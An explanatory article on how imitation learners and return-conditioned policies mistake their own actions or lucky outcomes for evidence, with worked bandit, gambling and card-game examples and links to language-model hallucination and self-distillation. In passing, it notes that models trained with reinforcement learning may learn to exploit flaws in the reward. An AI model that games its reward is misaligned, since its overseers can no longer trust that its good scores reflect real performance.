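Drivers who have heard the weather forecast slow down when a road may be icy, even if they can see no ice. A car trained to imitate recordings of their driving has no forecast. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe how this can go wrong if the car remembers its recent actions. In the recordings, fast driving is good evidence of a dry road, because drivers who expected ice were going slowly. A car that is going fast may therefore infer from its own speed that there is no ice, and keep driving fast.

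The driver cloned with the brake light in view had the true cause, the pedestrian, among its inputs. Here the recorded inputs don't include the cause, so choosing among them can't recover it. A demonstrator who acts on information that the learner can't see is called a privileged expert. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers sometimes create one on purpose, by training an expert in simulation with full access to the state of the world and then using it to teach a policy that has fewer inputs. This has worked for walking robots and for driving, so a privileged expert doesn't always mislead the imitator. Whether it does depends largely on how the imitator treats its own past actions.

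### One prize, one frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a choice between two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Both arrangements are equally likely. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The recordings show which box the expert opened, A, and what was inside, O, but not the arrangement, Θ.

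A sequence model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both facts are correct, and the model's reasoning about the expert is sound. Once the expert has opened box a, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = a | a) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1
P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about the arrangement, so sampling from its prediction of the expert amounts to picking at random. If it then puts its own choice into the same formula, it becomes certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked, though its real chance is one half. The model has treated its own action as evidence about the world, an error Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

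The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which deletes the arrow from Θ to A:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½
P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

This is the adjustment formula from the ice cream example, with the arrangement of the boxes in place of the weather. The model can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own choice of box.

The correct update depends on the causal graph. Suppose a stagehand waits until someone has chosen a box and then slips the prize into it. The recordings would look the same, but choosing a box would now determine where the prize is, so certainty about its location would be justified. If the arrangement is visible before the choice, conditioning and intervening agree, as they did once the ice cream seller knew the weather. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the error because its models describe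 only how the environment responds to each action, not why the agent took it. Ortega and colleagues also see a parallel in the brain. It sends the sensory system a copy of each motor command so that a person's own movements don't register as outside events, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

### How a failure can raise confidence

With two boxes, the delusion ends as soon as the lid comes off, but it can last much longer when the evidence is noisy. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed bandit, a row of five slot machines, or arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. The imitator sees the pulls and payouts but does not know which arm is best.

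The two ways of updating differ in one factor, the probability of the action:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)
Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 at random and gets nothing. Before the pull, its belief that arm 3 is best was 1/5.

| | Weight if arm 3 is best | Weight for each other arm | Belief in arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.03/0.09 = 1/3 |
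| Intervening | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.05/0.65 ≈ 0.08 |

A failed pull should lower the imitator's confidence in the arm, but under conditioning it raises that confidence from 1/5 to 1/3. The conditioning imitator treats its own random pull as an expert's. An expert's pull multiplies the odds of the chosen arm over any other by six, and a failure divides them by only three, so the odds double. After five failed pulls in a row on arm 3, the conditioning imitator's belief in that arm would be 0.89, compared with 0.001 for an intervening imitator.

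Ortega and colleagues print three runs of twenty pulls for each kind of update, and arm 1 is the best arm in all of them. Under conditioning, one imitator pulled arm 3 nineteen times and never tried arm 1, although only five of its pulls were rewarded. Another pulled arm 2 fourteen times, and the third happened to settle on arm 1. Under intervention, all three imitators tried several arms first and then made eight or nine of their last ten pulls on arm 1. (These runs are more repetitive than expected from the stated probabilities. Even an imitator certain of arm 3 should choose it only 60% of the time, as the expert would, and would then pull it nineteen times in twenty in about one run in 2,000. Perhaps the printed runs used a more reliable expert.) Vuorio and colleagues repeated the experiment using a network with memory, trained by plain cloning. The network closely matched the conditioning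 imitator and did much worse than the expert when it had to choose the arms itself.

The intervening imitator uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying arms out against using the one that looks best. It chooses each action with probability Σ_θ P(a | θ) P(θ), which is equivalent to drawing one hypothesis about the best arm from its current beliefs and acting as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. Under broad conditions it converges to the expert's policy, because a wrong guess leads to a pull whose result tends to count against the guess. However, Vuorio and colleagues note that it may not find the best arm as fast as possible, since the fastest search can require deliberate exploration.

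### When the delusion lasts

Swamy and colleagues used the same bandit and varied how often the expert errs and how noisy the feedback is. For each setting, they ran 100 trials and checked whether the imitator still made more mistakes than the expert after 2,000 pulls. The intervening imitator matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning imitator either matched the expert or kept pulling the arm it had started with, which they call latching. A small change in the expert's error rate or the feedback noise could switch it from one outcome to the other.

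A short calculation shows where the tipping point lies. Let the expert pull the best arm with probability p and each other arm with probability q, and let the best arm pay with probability r and the others with 1 − r. Suppose a conditioning imitator is almost certain of a wrong arm. On each pull, the logarithm of its odds for that arm against the best one changes on average by

(p − q) ln(p/q) − (p + q)(2r − 1) ln(r/(1 − r))

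The first term is the false evidence from the imitator's own actions, and the second is the real evidence from payouts. In Ortega and colleagues' bandit, the result is 0.90 − 0.38, which is positive, so the wrong belief tends to grow stronger. The two terms balance when r/(1 − r) = p/q, so the imitator can expect to recover only if a payout is stronger evidence about the best arm than an expert's choice would be. Here r/(1 − r) is 3 and p/q is 6. The imitator could expect to recover if r were above 6/7, or if the expert were worse. An expert who picked the best arm only 40% of the time and each other arm 15% would lower p/q to 2.7. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that cloning worked over a wider range of feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes.

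The delusion is negligible when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden variable. If the best arm paid 99% of the time and the others 1%, a single failure would cut the belief that the pulled arm is best to 1.5% under conditioning and 0.3% under intervention, and either imitator would try another arm. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be like this. Vuorio and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which the expert acts deterministically and the environment responds noisily. They also expect the delusion to cause problems when the hidden variable always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment only in some places. Driving on an icy road is an example, since a driver who knows about the ice slows down well before the tyres lose grip.

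### Asking what the expert would have done

So far the imitator has been given the probabilities and has only needed to combine them correctly. To train a network to do this, Ortega and colleagues let the imitator act during training while an expert advises it. The trainer draws a value for the hidden variable and shows it only to the expert. The imitator predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the imitator's loss is −log of the probability it gave to that action. The trainer then discards the expert's action, so the only actions in the imitator's memory are its own. This is counterfactual teaching, because nobody carries out the expert's action. For observations the method uses factual teaching, in which the imitator predicts what the environment will return and its loss depends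 on what the environment actually returns.

In recordings of the expert playing the bandit, the pull after "arm 3, no payout" is arm 3 in 27% of cases (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.1), because the expert's choice of arm 3 is evidence that the arm is good. But if the imitator pulls arm 3 at random, gets no payout, and the trainer then asks the expert what to do next, the answer is arm 3 in only 14% of cases. The history is identical in both cases, so the network learns whichever frequency its training labels contain. Only the second frequency is useful to a policy that chooses its own actions.

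DAgger collects its labels in much the same way, but it is meant to correct distribution shift, so its advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When a variable is hidden from the learner, it still has to ask the expert, even with a larger network and more data, because its 27% estimate is already exact but is an estimate of the wrong quantity.

Recordings cannot supply these answers. If the imitator pulls arm 2 where the recorded expert pulled arm 3, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The trainer can't switch to another recording that begins with arm 2 either, because the best arm may be different in that one. Ortega and colleagues stress that a dataset containing every possible sequence would have the same problem. They left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and any solution must add assumptions about the hidden variable.

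Vuorio and colleagues found assumptions that suffice. The hidden variable must stay fixed throughout each recording, and each recording must be endlessly long and include every action in every situation infinitely often. One can then estimate from recording i alone how its environment responds, p̂_i(s′ | s, a), and how its expert behaves. When the imitator acts, it weights the recordings by how well their environments explain what it has seen so far:

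weight(i) ∝ Π_t p̂_i(s_(t+1) | s_t, a_t)

It then averages the experts' policies using these weights. The product leaves out the probabilities of the actions, as the intervening update requires. Long recordings of the bandit would satisfy the assumptions, because the expert sometimes pulls every arm and the recordings therefore show how often each one pays. Recordings of the boxes would not, because the expert never opens the box with the frog, so they never show what happens after a mistake.

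Few real recordings meet these conditions, so Vuorio and colleagues' practical method lets the imitator explore the environment without an expert. A network learns to infer the hidden variable from how the environment responds. The trainer then uses this network to infer the variable from the expert's recordings, and clones the expert with the inferred value as an extra input. They tested the method on a moon lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. Plain cloning did far worse than cloning that was given the hidden variable. The new method matched DAgger in two of the tasks and came close in the third. GAIL beat plain cloning only on the lander.

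Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result about the long-run gap between the expert's average reward and the imitator's. If the imitator trains on its own behaviour and can consult the expert, the gap is at most ε × H, where ε is the error that remains in matching the expert after a long time and H is the most reward the expert can lose in recovering from one mistake. Early errors drop out of the average. For cloning, the corresponding limit is the sum of all errors in the episode, including those made before the imitator had enough information to avoid them, and in some problems the gap is that large. The ε × H guarantee is useful only where the imitator can gradually infer the hidden variable and early mistakes are reversible, so it wouldn't help a car that detects ice only by sliding off the road.

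In their test with a running robot whose target speed was hidden, giving the clone its last five steps made it perform worse on average, while DAgger's performance did not drop sharply. They regard latching and the copycat problem as the same effect, and conclude that an imitator must interact with its environment to avoid it. Vuorio and colleagues' theorem is an exception, but it requires unusually complete recordings. Hiding past actions from the policy, as some remedies for copying try to do, can't fully solve the problem here, because an imitator can use a payout only if it remembers which arm it pulled.

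### When the causal graph is known

The imitators discussed so far discover the hidden variable as they go. Causal imitation learning instead studies whether someone who knows the causal graph can choose inputs that make imitation safe from the start. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) builds on a test called the sequential π-backdoor criterion. For each action X_t, the criterion requires a set Z_t of variables that the imitator can observe, such that X_t and the final outcome are independent given Z_t in a modified causal graph. In this graph, all later actions follow the imitator's policy, and the arrows leading out of X_t are deleted. An action that can't affect the outcome passes automatically. For a given causal graph, the criterion fully determines whether imitation is possible.

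The two-box example fails this test. The arrangement affects both the expert's choice and the contents of the box, and the imitator sees nothing that blocks the path between them. A label on the boxes showing the arrangement would block that path.

Tagor and colleagues' main example is a simulated four-legged robot that must cross a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass to tell it. The wind disturbs the compass and also pushes the robot, so the compass reading in the recordings correlates with the expert's turns partly because of the wind. An imitator that uses the compass steers into walls when the wind changes. The criterion excludes the compass and keeps the robot's position, joint angles and velocities.

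Choosing the right inputs did not guarantee success over long distances. Plain cloning with the compass removed reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71% in a large one and 31% with a humanoid robot, because small errors accumulated. A version of GAIL with the same inputs reached 85%, 13% and zero on those tasks. Tagor and colleagues combined the chosen inputs with two newer algorithms that learn from the imitator's own attempts as well as from the recordings, and averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. Methods that used every input almost never succeeded. But the researchers built the confounding into these tasks and supplied the correct graph. The example doesn't strictly satisfy the criterion either, because the robot's orientation is hidden, so the chosen inputs allow only an approximation of the expert.

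Other recent work relaxes the assumption that the expert sees everything relevant. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides the hidden variables into those the expert can see and noise that nobody sees. The settings of Swamy and colleagues and of Vuorio and colleagues are special cases without that noise. The framework also lets the expert's private information change during an episode. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains that an imitator in this setting should use its history to recover what the expert knew, while ignoring correlations that come only from the noise.

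### Writers who knew more than the model

Language models learn mostly from text whose writers knew things that they didn't write down. A pretrained model is thus a clone of a great many privileged experts, and when it generates text, its own words become part of the input for the next prediction. Suppose a user supplies the first word, x₁, the model generates x₂ and the user supplies x₃. Let θ stand for whatever the writer knew or intended. Ortega and colleagues compare two beliefs about θ:

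P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₂ | θ, x₁) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)
P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂) P(x₁ | θ) P(θ)

A model trained only to predict text treats x₂ as if it came from someone who knew θ. The correct belief leaves out the factor for x₂. In one imagined example, a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and later repeats the guess even though the customer has twice said that the menu is tacos. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that guesses a paper's author is "Maxwell" and then takes its own sentence as confirmation. If the prompt included the menu or the paper's title page, the model would have little left to infer from its own words. If generated text goes back into the training data unmarked, the next model will learn the guesses as though informed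 people had written them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's own errors lead to more errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and had the models keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. They then inserted a chosen share of mistakes into the record of the model's earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if it updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so old mistakes did not automatically produce new ones. Accuracy still fell as the share of mistakes rose. Even very large models, which were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, got worse when the record contained errors.

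This resembles self-delusion, but the task hides no facts, since the dictionary is in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, a model's tendency to continue patterns in its input, and describe a drift towards a "personality" that makes errors. Both explanations can hold if the hidden variable is the writer's carefulness. In human text, a page full of wrong sums is evidence of a careless writer, who will probably get the next sum wrong too. But the experiment can't show that the models make this inference.

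Qwen3 models that reason before answering, which were trained with reinforcement learning, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training directs a model towards getting the task right instead of continuing the text, or that the model works out each turn afresh. They found that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that answer directly, but telling them to check their work did not fully fix the problem. Recovery may be harder in conversation than in arithmetic. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and others in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover.

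### Experts who never need to ask

An imitator needs more than a correct update about its own actions. Suppose the prize in the box game is worth 1, the frog is worth −1, and peeking lowers the player's score by 0.1. The expert already knows the answer, so it never peeks. An imitator that copies the expert never peeks either and scores 0 on average, although it could score 0.9 by peeking first. Counterfactual teaching doesn't help, because an expert asked for advice always names a box instead of suggesting a peek.

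Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this argument about language models. A person who knows a fact will not ask about it, so a model that clones the person will not ask either. If the model doesn't know the fact, it has to guess and then act as confidently as someone who had observed it. This is the rule behind Thompson sampling, P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h), where h is the hidden information. A wrong guess in the bandit uses one pull and produces evidence, but in a written answer it may produce only a false statement, with no sign that the model lacked information.

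Gao adds that, conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrator will gather information it doesn't need. The mismatch can also be in skill rather than information. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a clone that is bad at mental arithmetic will also use the calculator too rarely. Reinforcement learning counteracts these problems because overconfidence lowers the reward, but the model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

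John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar claim about fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a model on example answers written by people. As The Decoder reports, his example is a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the annotator knows the answer ("Solo") but the model hasn't learned it, training on the correct answer teaches the model to produce an answer whether or not it has learned one. Annotators usually can't tell which facts the model has learned. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) proposes restricting the facts in the example answers to those the model has already learned, so that training teaches it the style of a good answer without teaching it to guess.

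There is evidence that cloning is not the main cause of at least one kind of fabrication. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) examines why models trained on new facts make mistakes about facts they previously answered correctly. After a model was trained to place an invented city called "Bergadena" in Greece, it began to give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Training it to place "Loc_fcfb42" in Greece had no such effect, even with many new facts of this kind. Both places were new to the model, so if the errors came from a general habit of guessing, both names should have caused them. The paper attributes the errors mainly to interference between similar stored facts. This doesn't refute Schulman, whose claim concerns questions that the model could never answer.

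A more direct test of a privileged teacher comes from mathematics. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had a model with 7 billion parameters solve problems with and without the correct solution in its prompt. Without the solution, it used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" an average of 182.5 times per answer. With the solution, it used them 8.8 times, and its answers were about a seventh as long. They then trained copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind and tested them on four sets of problems, without solutions:

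| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every training answer was correct, so mistakes in the data cannot explain the drop. The model seems to have learned to write like someone who had already seen the solution. The guided answers expressed less doubt, but they were also shorter because they left out most of the working, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the drop.

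Kim and colleagues also tried on-policy self-distillation, which is close to counterfactual teaching. The model writes its own answer, and a copy that has seen the solution gives its probabilities for the next word at each step. The score on AIME 2024 still fell by about 40%, whereas reinforcement learning on correct final answers raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. The drop is what we would expect from the peeking example, because a teacher that has seen the solution can correct the student's own attempts but rarely demonstrates uncertainty. In chemistry, however, the same method improved scores quickly while shortening the answers. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that confident shortcuts work when the training problems cover a narrow range and the test problems resemble them.

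Later results are also mixed. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares two setups that improved after training with a teacher that saw full solutions with one that got worse, and finds that the kind of information given to the teacher matters a great deal. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews possible remedies. One is to give the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself, so that it can approve several lines of reasoning. Another is to show a second teacher the answer without the problem, measure how much of the teaching signal comes from the answer alone, and subtract that part. A third is to ignore the teacher wherever it disagrees too strongly with the student, since this suggests that the teacher is relying on something the student can't see.

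## A policy that is asked for a high score

Cloning a record of mostly poor play produces a poor player. But if every recorded game also has a score, a model can learn what players did in the games that went well, and a program can then do the same. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this idea to offline reinforcement learning, using the kind of network that underlies language models. Each recorded game becomes a sequence

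R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where s is an observation, a is an action, and R̂ is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the game. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence. During training it therefore always knows how well the rest of the game will go.

The future return is unknown while the model plays, so the user sets a high target return. The model predicts which action would come next in a game with that return, and the program carries out the action. The program then subtracts the reward received from the target, and the model predicts the next action. A policy that works like this is called a return-conditioned policy, and it never estimates an action value.

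The method can outperform the players it learned from. Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a small network of nodes, with a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. When given the highest possible return as its target, the model produced shortest paths, although none of the walks in its training data had been directed toward the goal. On recordings of simulated walking robots, where 100 is an expert's score, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for plain cloning and 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a standard offline method that estimates action values.

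### When the high score was luck

Suppose a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise. A record of 1,000 choices contains both equally often:

| Action | Times chosen | Paid 10 | Paid 5 | Lost 10 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 | −8 |

The user asks for a return of 10, the highest in the record. All 50 choices that paid 10 were gambles, so

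P(gamble | return 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

The policy gambles every time and averages 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. More data would not change this, because every return of 10 did follow a gamble, so the prediction is already correct. But the user needs to know how often a gamble leads to a 10, and P(return 10 | do(gamble)) is only 0.1. Conditioning on a return of 10 selects only the gambles that won, and so credits the action with wins that also required luck. The policy copies the action from those records, but the luck came afterward and no policy can copy it.

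The gambling record has no hidden common cause. It correctly shows that gambles lose 8 on average, so a method that estimated action values from it would choose the safe action. Ortega and colleagues describe a different fault, in which something hidden influences both the action and the result. They point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so a model that conditions on the goal as if it had observed it draws false conclusions about the hidden variable. In the ice cream example, 365 of the 450 recorded sales came on days when the seller wore shorts, so a model asked for a sale suggests shorts 81% of the time, although clothes have no effect on sales. The model treats the requested sale as evidence of sunshine, and sunshine goes with shorts.

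Recording the weather fixes the seller's confusion here too. Recording the luck wouldn't help the gambler, because it isn't determined yet when the agent chooses. The gambler's policy has to average over the possible results of each action instead of selecting the records with the best results.

### Return conditioning in games of chance

The early tests did not reveal this fault because they used simulated robots and Atari games, in which chance plays little or no part. If an action always has the same result, repeating a sequence of actions that once scored highly will do so again. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, therefore built three offline tasks that involve chance.

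The first is a gambling task in which the recorded player chose among three actions at random. One action always scores 1. Another scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the recordings that scored 1 used this second action, so a policy asked for a score of 1 chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17.

The second task is Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the recordings come from a strong player, and half from one that always drops pieces in that column, relying on the opponent not to block. The third is a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile.

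The table gives the best score each method reached, where the highest possible average is 1. ESPER is the remedy Paster and colleagues propose.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's score of 0.80 in Connect Four may be an error, because the paper's text says that return conditioning never averaged more than 0.2 in this game, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

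### When asking for a return is sound

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, identify conditions under which the method works. With unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy reweights the recorded player's choices:

π(a | s, R) = β(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the recorded player took action a in situation s, and R is the requested return. Let α be the share of recordings that achieve the requested return from the start. Let ε be the greatest chance that an action has anything other than its usual result. If the target falls by each reward received, as it does in a Decision Transformer, then for a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1,

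requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

If ε is zero, the policy achieves any return it is asked for, as long as that return appears in the recordings. Asking for the best achievable return then gives an optimal policy. This holds even if the starting situation varies at random.

A small ε is not enough, because α may be small too. In the gambling example, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so ε/α is 2, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The ratio would still be 2 if the gamble paid off once in 1,000 tries, because ε would be 0.001 and α would be 0.0005.

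In the first gambling example, a user could get the safe action by asking for 5 instead of 10. But sometimes no request makes the policy reliably choose the best action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which the only returns are 0 and 1. Suppose a good action returns 1 in 90% of cases but makes up only 100 of 1,000 records, while a bad action returns 1 in 10% of cases and makes up the other 900. Each action then has 90 successes, so a policy asked for 1 chooses each action half the time. It averages 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the recorded player and 0.9 for always choosing the good action.

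The method has other limits even when nothing is random. One recording may show a good route from A to B and another a good route from B to C. A method based on action values can join these routes, which is called stitching, but a return-conditioned policy generally cannot, because it learns from the returns of whole recordings. For the same reason, the number of recordings it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

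### Asking only for what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a recording reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to each action. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition because it shows that the gamble won, whereas "the player gambled" does because it is true whether the gamble wins or loses.

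ESPER looks for goals that pass this test. It first trains a network to sort the recordings into clusters that help to predict the player's actions but don't help a second network to predict what the environment did next. It then replaces each recording's return with the average return of its cluster, and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these averages. In the gambling example, the ideal clusters would be "safe", labelled 5, and "gamble", labelled −8, so a user who asked for the highest label would get the safe action. In an environment without randomness, each recording can have its own cluster, and the method becomes an ordinary Decision Transformer.

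Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER ignores randomness in the rewards themselves, and that two quite different clusters can have the same average, which leads the policy to mix their behaviour. Their method conditions on a learned summary z of the future, under two constraints:

MI(r_t ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0 and MI(s_(t+1) ; z | history, s_t, a_t) = 0

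MI, or mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The constraints allow z to describe the player's later actions but not the luck in the next reward or observation. A separate network estimates the average return for each z. To act, the program samples many values of z and conditions the policy on the one with the highest estimate.

Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return then equals the estimate if training leaves no errors and actions have the same effects in use as in the recordings. The second assumption fails for the ice cream seller, because the person's own choices depended on the weather and the seller's suggestions do not. The method therefore corrects for luck that follows an action but not for a hidden cause that precedes it.

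They tested the method on FrozenLake, a game where the player randomly slips sideways on ice. When 70% of the recorded player's moves were random, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain cloning, while their method still did reasonably well. Their method also came close to the best possible score in the example with rare good actions.

Luck can also come from other agents. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) considers games in which a high return may be due to a weak opponent. According to the paper, an earlier fix, which conditions on the worst-case return instead of the recorded one, gives accurate values only if the game itself involves no chance.

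### Return conditioning in 2025 and 2026

This fault is now well known. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that return conditioning can lead a policy to choose risky gambles even with infinite data, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls stitching its central limitation. The Decision Transformer's advantage on the original kind of task is also in doubt. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared it with a simpler procedure that keeps only the best recordings and clones them. On nine sets of robot recordings that gave the reward only at the end, the simpler procedure scored higher on seven and averaged 78.2, against 75.4 for the Decision Transformer. Its network had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

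But filtering also selects for luck. In the gambling example, the best 10% of the 1,000 choices are the 50 winning gambles and 50 safe choices. A policy cloned from these choices would gamble half the time and average −1.5, no better than the original player.

Developers of language models often use a similar filter. They generate many answers, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the model on those. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this training cannot make a policy worse on average if success matches the true objective. The proof assumes that the model fits the successful examples exactly. The gambling example doesn't contradict this result, because getting a return of 10 is a different objective from getting the highest average return. If the user cared only about getting a 10, gambling would be the right choice.

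Russo also shows how to define success faithfully, by rescaling the returns to run from 0 to 1 and counting each record as a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. The safe action's return of 5 becomes 0.75, so it succeeds 75% of the time, while the gamble succeeds 10% of the time. A policy that copies the successes chooses the safe action 88% of the time (0.75/0.85). Its average return is about 3.5, compared with −1.5 in the records.

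With this definition, the typical failure is to change too little. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and both appear equally often in the record, copying the successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Developers can get larger improvements by counting only high returns as successes, but this brings back the risk of rewarding luck. Russo's example has 99 volatile options that average 0.5 and one steady option that averages 0.9. A moderately high threshold favours the steady option, but a very high one favours the volatile options, because only they produce extreme results often enough.

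Generating text involves no luck of this kind, because choosing a word just adds that word to the text. But Paster and colleagues count conversation among the tasks with randomness, because the model doesn't control the other person's reply.

### A good opening that weak players waste

Return conditioning can also make a policy too cautious. Douglas and colleagues show this with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best plan. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next. A player who starts with a diamond and later chooses a heart always loses.

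Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond they win only a quarter of the time, because they usually spoil the sequence with a heart. After a first heart they win half the time. Among winning games, therefore,

P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

A model asked for a win starts with a heart two times out of three. If it started with a diamond, it would play diamonds for the rest of the game, because every recorded win that began with a diamond continued that way. But the model chooses its first card as if a random player were going to choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence because the predictions describe the players in the data, while a different policy will finish the game. A larger model would make the same choice, since 1/3 is the correct figure for the recorded players.

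The formula of Brandfonbrener and colleagues also accounts for this. It weights each action by how often success followed when the *recorded* players made all the later choices. An action that leads to success only when followed by skilful play therefore gets too little weight if skilful play is rare in the data.

### Retraining on the model's own games

The remedy that Douglas and colleagues propose is to let the conditioned policy play, keep its wins and train on them. They write the new policy as

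G(π)(a | s) = p_π(a | s, R = 1)

where R = 1 means a win and p_π is the probability when policy π plays. They measure incoherence by how much this operation changes the policy, adding up the differences over all situations:

κ(π) = Σ_s KL( G(π)(a | s), π(a | s) )

KL again measures the distance between probability distributions. By their theorem, if the first policy gives every action some chance in every situation, repeating G leads to an optimal policy in the limit, and the incoherence falls to zero. The theorem applies to tasks of limited length with finitely many situations and actions and a single win-or-lose reward at the end. It assumes exact probabilities instead of a trained network.

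In the card game, the steps are easy to calculate:

| Policy | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Conditioned on a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round of conditioning makes the best opening rarer, even though the policy wins more often. After that, the data come from a player who always completes a sequence of diamonds, so a first diamond wins twice as often as a first heart, and the odds of opening with a diamond double with each round.

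Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on noughts and crosses with a small model similar to a Decision Transformer. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent that moved at random. They then trained it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the process. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5:

| Model, asked to win | Score when moving first | Score when moving second |
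|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| Retrained once | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Retrained twice | 0.833 | 0.683 |

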